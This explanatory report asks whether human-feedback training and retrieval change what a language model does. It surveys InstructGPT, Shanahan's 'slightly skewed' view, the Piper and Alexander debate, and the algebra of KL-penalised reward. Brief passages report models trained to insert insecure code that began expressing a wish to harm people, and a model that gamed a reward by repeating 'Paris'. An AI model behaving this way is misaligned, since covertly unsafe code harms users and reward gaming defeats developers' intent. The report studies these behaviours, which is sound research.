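# Do training on human feedback and document retrieval change what a language model does?

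## What a base model, human feedback training and retrieval are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. Most then train it further on answers that people wrote or preferred. Many products built on these models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also search a collection of documents and add what they find to the model's input before it answers.

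People disagree about how much the later training steps change a model. In *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, BorisTheBrave objects to calling these models "next token predictors" and concluding that they only guess. The post argues that after reinforcement learning, a model is no longer trying to predict a particular token in any meaningful sense. A reader replied that nobody who uses the phrase denies the later training, and that many of the models' weaknesses, such as skills that are strong only where training data is plentiful, seem to come from the large part prediction plays in making the models. The two could agree on nearly everything about how the models work, which is the subject of this section.

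### Tokens, prediction and sampling

A language model reads and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train a model, developers split text into pairs, each containing the text so far and the token that came next. BorisTheBrave's example is "The cat sat on the mat", which yields "The" followed by "cat", then "The cat" followed by "sat", and so on. For each pair, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training then adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next gets a little more probability and the others a little less.

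The prediction loss measures how badly the network did. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. If the network gave "sat" a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69; if it gave "sat" one chance in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Over a text of N tokens, training lowers the average:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token n | tokens 1 to n−1)

This formula does not measure truth or usefulness, so a model can lower its loss by learning to predict a false sentence that thousands of web pages repeat. A base model is a network that has had only this training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text used for one model at more than 10 trillion tokens.

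"Next token" describes only the output. The input can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and training adjusts the computation on all of them together, so a calculation made early in a passage can help predict words much further on. Good prediction also takes more than grammar. BorisTheBrave points out that to continue "Nine plus nine makes", a model has to know the sum or at least have memorised it.

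A small program writes text by running the network in a loop. It feeds in the text so far, picks one token at random in proportion to the network's probabilities, adds that token to the text and repeats until it reaches a special end marker or a length limit. Base models and chatbots normally use the same loop, so producing one token at a time doesn't show whether a chatbot is still a predictor in any more interesting sense.

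### One prompt, two continuations

OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares GPT-3, a base model the company released in 2020, with InstructGPT, a further-trained version of it. Both received the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then with similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT answered, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw", and added that they sent the pictures back for everyone to see.

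GPT-3's continuation looks stupid only if one expects an answer. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained that the model was guessing at a pattern, as though the prompt were text on a random web page. The prompt could easily appear in a list of similar lines, and GPT-3 continued with more of them. OpenAI picked the example to make a point, and one sample from each model doesn't show how often either behaves this way. It also doesn't show whether GPT-3 was unable to explain the moon landing or just didn't process the prompt as a request.

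### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

InstructGPT set the pattern for most later work. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how they trained it in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had already been trained on internet text, a stage now known as pre-training. They then hired about 40 contractors and put the model through three more stages.

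The first was instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they had written themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 on these answers. The model was still learning to predict the next token, with the same kind of loss as before, but every example was now a request followed by a helpful reply. The team made 16 passes through the data. After the first pass, the model's loss on held-out answers was getting worse, but the contractors liked the answers it wrote better with further training.

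The team next trained a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team took a 6-billion-parameter copy of the instruction-tuned model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities, and trained it to output a single number, higher for the answer that the contractor preferred. A reward model built this way picked the preferred answer about 70% of the time on comparisons by contractors whose rankings were not used to train it, close to the rate of about 73% at which the contractors agreed with each other.

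The last stage was reinforcement learning, which gives RLHF, or human feedback training, its name. It used about 31,000 customer prompts and no human-written answers. The model wrote a complete answer to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) changed the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. A KL penalty reduced the score if the model's probabilities moved too far from those of the instruction-tuned model. The training signal was therefore a score for a whole answer that the model had written itself, rather than the next token in an existing text.

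This stage still included some training on prediction. Reinforcement learning alone made the model worse at several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, so Ouyang and colleagues mixed in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pre-training text. Unless they note otherwise, the models they call InstructGPT were trained with this mixture. The best-known early example of human feedback training was therefore trained both to score highly on a reward model and to predict web text.

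Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions. In a fairer comparison, with the best of this text placed before every GPT-3 prompt, the preference for InstructGPT fell to 71%. A well-chosen prompt therefore closed part of the gap without any further training, but most of InstructGPT's advantage remained.

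These percentages measure the preferences of a particular group of people. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and they followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. A second group, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely been fitted to the first group's quirks. But the instructions did affect its answers. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT produced an answer that said nobody could accurately predict the result and then went through the relevant factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging came partly from telling contractors to reward humility. Other gains are harder to attribute to taste. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT's output included made-up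 information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning together took under 2% as much computation as pre-training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), while instruction tuning the largest model took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60. OpenAI argued from this small share that the procedure had limited power to teach new abilities and mostly "unlocks" ones that GPT-3 already had. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since a small amount of training can in principle change behaviour a lot, and we can't tell from the amount of computation alone whether the training taught new abilities or unlocked existing ones.

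### Training in 2026

Developers still follow this order of stages. Everything after pre-training is usually called post-training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists three kinds of data for it: instruction tuning data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. Anthropic's system card for its September 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes post-training meant to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits a written statement of values, which the company calls a constitution. Anthropic also uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

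Anthropic's training mix for these models includes synthetic data, which is material generated by other models. If some of those other models had been trained on human feedback, a 2026 base model may have been trained on a lot of assistant-like text before anyone tunes it. GPT-3 is a cleaner starting point for comparison than its successors because it predates chatbots it could have copied.

The bigger change is that laboratories now supplement human comparisons, which are slow and expensive, with two other sources of reward. The first is feedback from AI. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replace a contractor's. People still write the principles, and people shaped the model that compares the answers, but nobody has to read the individual answers. The second is a program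 that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests. This method is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. BorisTheBrave distinguishes it from human feedback training and credits it with much of the models' skill at long, multi-step problems. People's preferences affect the score only through the choice of problems and checks.

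In this report, a tuned model is any base model after further training on instructions, human judgements or other rewards, and "human feedback training" refers only to training in which people's preferences supply the score. Reinforcement learning of some kind is now central to the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through it to produce a long chain of thought, or working text, before they reply, and to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes as they do so. But neither OpenAI's account of how it trained GPT-6 Astra nor Anthropic's account of Fable 5.1 breaks the training down by source of reward, which makes it hard to tell what human feedback does. If a tuned model from 2026 solves problems that its base model cannot, the improvement may come from rewards for answers that can be checked, and human preferences may have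 changed little more than the model's tone.

### Retrieval

Retrieval augmentation, in its simplest form, changes only the model's input, whereas the training stages all change its weights. If someone asks a chatbot when the local library closes today, the software around the model turns the question into a search query and runs it against a store of documents, which may be the web or a company's own files. It puts the passages that match best, such as the library's page of opening hours, into the model's input next to the question. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, as usual, continuing a text that now includes the opening hours. Its weights stay the same, so if the question is asked again without the page, the model has only the information in its weights to draw on.

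Researchers call the information stored in a model's weights parametric memory. The model can reproduce this information without being given a document, but it stops at the date the training data ends. The training data of Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, runs to June 2026, so the model has information about later events only if its input includes it.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name "retrieval-augmented generation". Its outside store was a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One network turned the question into a list of numbers, and a search found the passages whose lists matched it most closely. The system then joined each of the top passages, typically five or ten, to the question and passed the result to BART, a text-generating network with 400 million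 parameters. Unlike the plain version above, this one involved training, with BART and the network that encoded the questions trained together.

Such a system still draws on its weights when it has documents. On one set of questions, it was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When Lewis and colleagues gave BART the words "The Sun" and no documents, it completed the title of Hemingway's novel *The Sun Also Rises*. A correct answer from a system with retrieval therefore does not prove that the documents supplied it.

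The model is the network that outputs token probabilities, while the system is the whole product, including the sampling loop, search and any other tools. Adding a search engine changes what the system can do, but whether it changes the model is a separate question. When people argue about "the AI", some often mean the model and others the system.

### Grounding and understanding

Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about, such as the word "moon" and the moon. Engineers also call an answer "grounded" when a retrieved document supports it, which is a relation between two pieces of text. Understanding has no agreed definition. Some people say a model understands a sentence if it can use the sentence correctly in many different tasks, while others also require referential grounding, the right sort of internal processing, or conscious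 experience.

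## Deciding what would count as a change

Human feedback training changes a model's weights and its answers, as the two replies about the moon landing showed, and nobody in the dispute denies this. People disagree about whether a tuned model is still doing the same kind of thing as before, and "what the model is doing" can mean at least four things: what goes into the network and comes out (the interface), what the output probabilities are probabilities of (the target), the computation that produces them (the mechanism), or what training selected the outputs for (the function). A change in one doesn't necessarily change the others.

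### Interface, target, mechanism and function

Checking the interface only requires looking at what the network accepts and returns. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a large language model as "a machine that predicts the next token". Base and tuned models both fit that description, because both take in tokens and return a probability for each possible next one. The interface did change in InstructGPT's reward model, which returns a score instead of predicting tokens.

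An unchanged interface is little evidence that a model's behavior is unchanged, though. A network with random weights also takes in tokens and returns probabilities, but it produces gibberish. If keeping the interface meant that nothing important had changed, pre-training would not have changed anything important either. The most common error in this dispute is to argue that a tuned model must still be doing what the base model did because it still outputs one token at a time. BorisTheBrave compares writing with driving across a city. Every driver makes turns one at a time, so a passenger can't tell from this whether the driver has planned a route.

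The target is harder to define. When a base model gives "sat" a probability of 30% after "The cat", the number is an estimate of how often "sat" comes next in text like its training text. The estimate can be wrong, and one can test such estimates by checking whether tokens given 30% turn up about 30% of the time in new text.

Researchers who work on reinforcement learning interpret the same number differently. They call a model a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes next-token prediction as the source of that policy. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next token, which is added to the text. The reward is zero until the end marker, when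 the reward model scores the whole sequence. On this interpretation, 30% is how often the model will write "sat", and it doesn't have to match anything in the world. It might still be a good estimate of how people write, but the training no longer guarantees it.

The blogger Stephen Downes passes on Garrin McGoldrick's example of the difference. One chess system learns from grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another learns partly from games it has played itself and outputs the move most likely to win. In many positions they will choose the same move. But the first system has made a mistake if most grandmasters would have played something else, whereas the second has made a mistake only if a different move had a better chance of winning.

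A network's interface and training target don't determine how it computes its output. Two networks could give "eighteen" the same probability after "Nine plus nine makes" even if one has stored the sum and the other calculates it. To tell them apart, researchers have to record the activity inside each network, or alter it and see how the output changes. Training towards a new target could leave most of a network's internal computation unchanged.

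We can identify a model's function from its training history, without examining the network. Pre-training selects for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next, while human feedback training selects for answers that score well with a reward model. In this sense tuning clearly changes what a model does, but it doesn't have to replace the old function. Ouyang and colleagues kept some training on web text while tuning InstructGPT, so they selected it for both functions. Knowing what the trainers rewarded also isn't enough to work out how much the network changed, since a single step of reinforcement learning would add a new function and change almost nothing else.

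### The model and the product around it

One can ask each of these questions about the network alone or about the whole product. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a fictional chatbot built on a base model. If a user asks what country is south of Rwanda, the bare model may not answer, because questions in text are not very often followed immediately by their answers. The software therefore puts a hidden introduction before the question, which describes a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent and gives two short questions with their answers. The most likely continuation is now that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The product now answers questions, although no weight in the model has changed.

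Shanahan later arranged such products in a hierarchy, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). The bare model is at the bottom and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system. A simple chatbot adds a loop that samples tokens and another that alternates between the user's turns and its own. Systems that accept images, fetch web pages or run code are higher up, and robots are at the top. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each step up, because it applies most naturally to creatures that change their behaviour after finding something out. For the same reason, he treats a system that consults Wikipedia as a better candidate for beliefs than the model inside it, which remains a sequence predictor.

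### Shanahan's "slightly skewed" model of human text

Shanahan's 2022 paper also contains the most careful argument that tuning changes little. Shanahan says that prompting a base model amounts to asking which words are likely to follow in human writing. He thinks training on human feedback hardly changes this, and that the result is still a model of how tokens are distributed in human language, only "slightly skewed". He argues for this in three steps.

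Shanahan begins with an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half loathes. Given "Boris Frump is a", a base model might be as likely to produce a glowing compliment as a crude anatomical insult. If raters have been told to favour neutral answers, the tuned model will produce something like "a well-known politician". According to Shanahan, the question we are asking the model has changed only a little. We now ask which words, among those that users and raters would approve of, are most likely to follow.

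That small change in wording can hide a large change in the model's probabilities. Suppose the base model gave "a well-known politician" a probability of 1% and tuning raised it to 90%. The new figure would be a badly wrong estimate of how often people write that about Frump.

Shanahan's next step suggests the reply that the text being modelled has changed too. He treats the tuned model as equivalent to a base model with a larger training set, which adds to the original text enough writing by raters or users to outweigh the kinds of text they dislike. Most sentences about Frump in that larger set might well call him a well-known politician, in which case 90% would be a good estimate.

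Every language model predicts some collection of text as well as any predictor could, because no predictor can have a lower expected loss on text sampled from a model than the model itself. For example, a network that outputs only the word "banana" perfectly predicts text made up entirely of that word. So it is always true that a tuned model predicts some body of text, and the claim becomes interesting only when we specify what that text is like.

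Shanahan does specify it, since in his version people wrote the extra text. This is nearly true of instruction tuning, where contractors wrote the answers. It fits reinforcement learning less well, because the model writes the answers and people only judge them. Training can therefore favour an answer that every rater likes but none would have written. When a program checks the answers to mathematics problems, training can favour solutions that no person has written or judged.

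Shanahan's last step reverses the comparison by imagining an astronomical number of raters scoring the output of an untrained network. At first they see random tokens. Occasionally a fragment such as "the cat" appears by chance, the raters favour it, and it becomes more frequent. Over an immense time, phrases emerge, and then whole sentences. The network eventually has abilities comparable to those of an ordinary base model, although nobody trained it to predict existing text. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that made it.

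This is a good reason not to settle every question from the training history. But two networks with comparable abilities can have different targets. The base model insults Frump about half the time because people do. Feedback from raters who disliked crudeness would train the insults out, and the resulting network would be a poor guide to what people write about Frump, however fluent it became. We would need measurements to know how skewed a real tuned model is, and Shanahan's paper doesn't provide them.

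In the paper, Shanahan was concerned with when it is appropriate to use words like "belief" for chatbots, given how differently they work from people. Some readers took him to mean that chatbots are merely predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He replied in 2024 that he had never intended or endorsed that kind of reductionism, and regretted wording that allowed that reading. For instance, he had written that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now prefer "cast as".

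Even in the clarification, Shanahan defines a bare model as a function from a sequence of tokens to probabilities for the next one, and two sentences later calls it a model of the distribution of words in human language. Every tuned model he discusses is such a function, but some of them might not model that distribution.

### Predicting a character

More recently, three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a base model learns to simulate many kinds of characters because its training text is full of them. If developers lay out its input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful Assistant, it predicts what such an Assistant would write next. One early version of this setup put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. On this view, later training refines the model's picture of the Assistant, but the model still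 predicts what a character would say. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the network, the Assistant it simulates and the product that people use.

Unlike the enlarged collection of text, this account makes predictions that could turn out to be false. It implies that training on a narrow behaviour should push the Assistant towards the sort of character who would behave that way. Researchers found something like this when they trained models to slip insecure code into answers to simple programming requests. The models also began to express a wish to harm people. This wider change did not appear when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same in both cases, but writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest a malicious character.

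Other behaviour fits this account less well. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its working text that the sum was correct, began its reply by calling it incorrect, and then reversed itself again. People rarely write like that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying and failing to portray a coherent Assistant. They may be right, but their account is hard to refute because it attributes human-like behaviour to the character and other behaviour to a poor portrayal of it. They say they are unsure how complete the account is.

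Both this account and Shanahan's conflict with BorisTheBrave's view that a model no longer predicts in any meaningful sense after reinforcement learning. All three accept that the interface stays the same and that developers now reward something else, but they disagree about the target. Evidence about how accurately tuned models predict text, and whose text they predict, bears on which view is right.

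### Piper, a reader and Scott Alexander

Popular writers on this dispute mix the meanings more freely. In June 2025 Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models do not think and only make statistically informed guesses about the next word. Kelsey Piper replied in 2026 with *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* in The Argument. To show what a pure text predictor is like, she ran the base version of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. Given "who was the president in 1880", it invented a passage about the first president "to resign under fire". When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor and an old question, whereas Claude, a tuned model, attempted the poem.

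Piper concludes that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are not simply next-token predictors. She describes them instead as machines that interpret text and find the response their creators would most approve of. This describes their function and broadly matches how their makers train them. Her stronger claim is that almost all their intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pre-training. Comparing Claude with GPT-2 can't support that claim, because Claude is also much larger and newer. Testing it would require comparing a base model with a tuned model made from it.

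Piper also points out that a chatbot can write grammatical but very surprising text on request, which seems odd for a machine that can only choose likely words. But those words are unlikely only in ordinary text, and a good predictor should give them a high probability after a request for something surprising. Piper half concedes this when she calls the two tasks very similar. Her other evidence is that Claude installed GPT-2 for her within five minutes and modified a video game while she worked. Harper would have trouble explaining that away, but it is evidence about a product that can access Piper's files and run programs.

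A reader objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage. In the reader's view, fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions, hidden prompts shift it more, and almost all the information is in the base model anyway. If "next-token predictor" refers to the interface, the reader is right that every model is one, and Piper has no reason to dispute it. But her description of the function could still be right, because a shift in the probabilities can be small or enormous.

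The reader's other claims need evidence. At least for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues' comparison with a well-prompted GPT-3 is evidence against giving prompts most of the credit. Nearly all the information could come from pre-training even if most of the useful behaviour depended on tuning, much as a person can know a language's vocabulary and be unable to hold a conversation in it. Piper and the reader only seem to disagree about this, because one is talking about behaviour and the other about information.

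Scott Alexander then joined the debate with the Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He praised Piper's account of the later training but thought that a reply based on extra layers of training didn't address the main mistake. He argued that people who put so much weight on next-token prediction confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. He added that brains, too, may learn largely by predicting what their senses will register next.

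His best evidence is a study by Anthropic of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. To predict the break, the model has to track how many characters into the line it is. A separate internal feature for every position would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single growing number would be too imprecise. The researchers found that Claude represents the count as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with the length of the line by rotating such curves. You could not have worked this out just from knowing that the model was trained to predict the next token.

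Alexander is therefore talking about mechanism, Piper mostly about function, and the reader about the interface. All three could be right. Alexander's point doesn't depend on the comparison with brains, which rests on a theory that neuroscientists have not settled. But it also applies to a base model, which has to predict line breaks as well. So "predictor" is a poor description of what happens inside any language model, but this doesn't show whether tuning changes what happens there.

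### When a function changes

Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, use the name "Justaism" for dismissing language models as "just" something simple without saying which critical capacity they lack. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) examine what "just" could mean here. (Downes is Stephen M. Downes of the University of Utah, not the blogger.) They begin by asking why people call a model a predictor rather than a number cruncher, since all it does is arithmetic. They suggest the reason is that developers adjusted the arithmetic in order to predict words, and that purpose makes the system a predictor.

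But then later training should count as well. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and it became a toy because its makers added colours and moulds to make it a better one. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but there is little sign that the company has reformulated the basic product for this, so on this view it remains a water displacer. Grzankowski and colleagues group language models with Play-Doh because developers have since optimised them for answering questions and giving advice.

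On this test, training can change what a model does, but prompting alone cannot. A base model with a clever introduction is being used for something it wasn't made to do, like WD-40 on a bicycle chain, even if its answers are as good as a tuned model's. This argument conflicts with Shanahan's thought experiment about the raters, though not over any fact about the network. By the philosophers' standard, a network built entirely from ratings was never a next-token predictor, whereas Shanahan cares less about its origin than about what it turned out to be. The philosophers had quoted him as a leading example of the "just" view, but he then said he didn't hold it. His claim that a tuned model still models human text is compatible with their claim that it has acquired a further function.

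Their second argument compares the view that a language model "just" predicts tokens with the idea that evolution is only about genes. Biologists distinguish replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as whole organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators survive. Likewise, a model produces a paragraph by predicting one token at a time, but explaining why the paragraph makes sense also requires the network of associations between tokens that the model has learned. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone doesn't explain why the baseball system gives bad advice about whisking eggs.

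Someone who defends the prediction view can easily reply that the two systems learned to predict different text. Base models also learn associations between tokens, so this argument, like Alexander's, gives no reason to think that tuning changes anything. The argument from function is the only one that applies to tuning, and it shows only that tuning changes a model's function.

### "Stochastic parrot"

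People often use "next-token predictor" and "stochastic parrot" interchangeably. The second phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Grzankowski and colleagues take it to mean that a model produces strings that people can interpret but whose meaning the model does not know. They point out that neither label implies the other. A system that predicts words might in principle be sensitive to their meaning, and real parrots imitate sounds without predicting words.

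The phrase now covers several complaints that would need different evidence. One is that a model only recombines fragments of text it has seen, which is a claim about mechanism that experiments can count against. Another is that a model cannot take responsibility for what it outputs. This complaint is mainly about social roles, so examining the network won't settle it. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025), an interview with Bender, discusses the phrase as a metaphor, and a metaphor doesn't specify what evidence would count against it. Bender's earlier argument with Alexander Koller, that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone, is more definite. It concerns referential grounding, so even a complete change of target, mechanism and function would not answer it unless the new training also connected the model's words to the things they are about.

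## Writing down what training on human feedback optimises

Shanahan claims that training on human feedback leaves a "slightly skewed" model of human text. This is partly a claim about the size of the skew, and we can calculate how large a skew the training optimises for. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty adjusts the network to raise a single number, and a little algebra gives the probabilities that would maximise it.

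### The objective and its optimum

Take one prompt, and let y stand for any complete answer to it. The starting model gives that answer a probability p(y), the tuned model gives it a probability q(y), and the reward model gives it a score r(y). Human feedback training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

objective = Σ q(y) × r(y) − β × Σ q(y) × log[q(y) / p(y)]

Both sums run over all possible answers. The first is the expected reward, the average score the tuned model would get if it answered the prompt many times. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the tuned model from the starting model. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. Developers choose β (beta), a positive number that sets the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of divergence. A large β keeps the tuned model close to the starting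 model.

The objective is highest when the tuned model's probabilities are

q*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To get them, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by Z, the total of all these products, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. With q* defined this way, the objective can be rearranged into

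objective = β × log Z − β × (KL divergence of q from q*)

Z depends only on the starting model, the rewards and β, so training can't change the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when q equals q*.

The starting model in this formula is usually an instruction-tuned model, as it was for InstructGPT, rather than the base model. A model trained on human feedback could therefore stay very close to the starting model and still produce text that differs somewhat from web text. InstructGPT's additional training on web text adds a term that this formula leaves out.

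### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is "Boris Frump is", using Shanahan's example of a divisive politician, and the only possible completions are an insult, praise and a neutral description. The starting model usually produces the insult or the praise, but the reward model scores the neutral description highest.

| Completion | Starting probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 2 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
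|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an idiot" | 0.60 | −1 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| "a hero" | 0.39 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| "a well-known politician" | 0.01 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.54 |

At β = 0.5, the multipliers are exp(−2), exp(0) and exp(4), or about 0.14, 1 and 55. The products are 0.081, 0.390 and 0.546, and dividing each by their sum, 1.017, gives the last column. A model that stayed at its starting probabilities would score −0.58 on the objective. One that always gave the neutral description would get the full reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The optimum scores 0.01, higher than both.

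"Slightly skewed" fairly describes the result at β = 2. The insult becomes somewhat less likely, the compliment somewhat more likely, and the neutral description is still rare. At β = 0.5, with the same rewards and starting model, the neutral description goes from 1% to 54%, and the KL divergence is about 40 times as large as at β = 2. The formula therefore supports Shanahan on the form of the change, since the optimum is the old distribution with its probabilities reweighted, but it does not limit the size of the change.

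β alone doesn't determine the size of the change either. Doubling both β and all the rewards leaves the optimum unchanged. Dymetman also works out the case where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To aim for 90% correct answers, developers need a β of about 0.23 if the starting model is right 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

A gradual change in β can also produce an abrupt change in what a model usually writes. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, show that a rare answer becomes more likely than a common one when the difference in their rewards, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their starting probabilities. The compliment starts out 39 times as likely as the neutral description, and the logarithm of 39 is about 3.7. With a reward difference of 2,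 the neutral description becomes the more likely answer once β falls below 0.55.

An answer that starts with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its reward, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. This rarely applies to real language models, which normally give every token at least a tiny probability. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the probability of a whole sequence can still be extremely small. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 in 10 million trillion trillion. A small enough β would make even that answer common at the optimum. In practice, the model learns only from answers it has sampled, and it would never sample this one unless training on similar answers had first made it more likely.

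### The optimum as Bayesian conditioning

The formula has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. Bayes' theorem multiplies the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence (the prior) by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to give the probabilities after the evidence (the posterior). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the starting model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the strength of the evidence and the optimum as the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the optimum is exactly the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

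For other rewards, they define a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability exp(reward/β). Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards can't be positive, but we can subtract the same amount from all of them without changing the optimum. In the Frump example, subtracting 2 gives rewards of −3, −2 and 0. A judge who followed this rule would approve the insult 0.25% of the time, the compliment 1.8% of the time and the neutral description always. If we sample completions from the starting model and keep only those the judge approves, we will keep about one in 54. Of these, 8% will be insults, 38% compliments and 54% neutral descriptions, as in the last column of the table.

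This is good support for the view that the result is still a reweighted predictor. Every completion in the filtered set came from the starting model, and the filter only changed how often each one appears. The support is even clearer when a program marks answers right or wrong. Dymetman shows that the optimum then approaches the starting model's distribution over correct answers as β approaches zero. If the starting model produced one correct proof twice as often as another, the optimum would keep that ratio.

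The equivalence isn't in doubt. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard method that approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution of a convenient kind. Korbak and colleagues go further, concluding that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about this kind of training. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty ruins a model's output, while methods that match a target distribution work well even when they aren't equivalent to reinforcement learning. They infer that the training succeeds because it matches the target.

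### Whether the reward is evidence

When a predictor conditions on a page being from an encyclopedia, we can check its predictions against real encyclopedia pages, but no existing collection of text lets us do the same for the imaginary judge. The judge's standards also depend on β, a setting that developers choose. Halving β squares every approval rate, which makes the "evidence" stronger even though nobody has learned anything new about the answers.

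The reweighting form also shows little by itself, because it fits any distribution q that gives probability only to answers the starting model could produce. Setting each answer's reward to β × log[q(y)/p(y)] makes q the optimum. Li and Liu use this choice of reward to describe instruction tuning as reweighting too, but warn that real instruction tuning constructs no such reward. Calling a tuned model a reweighted predictor is therefore informative only if we also say roughly how large the reweighting is, just as saying that it predicts some body of text is informative only with further detail.

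Developers often want the tuned model to depart from what people write. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. They say a model should be able to recognise the misconception, but that nobody wants a model to assert it in half its answers. A model that accurately predicts what people would write might assert it that often.

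### Training without the penalty

As β shrinks, the optimum puts more of its probability on the highest-scoring answer. At β = 0.1 in the Frump example, the other two completions have a combined probability of less than one in ten million. If there is no penalty and a single answer scores highest, the optimum gives that answer a probability of 1. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, the blog version of their paper, shows samples from a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough to earn the full reward, but the model came to produce "Paris" as often as possible.

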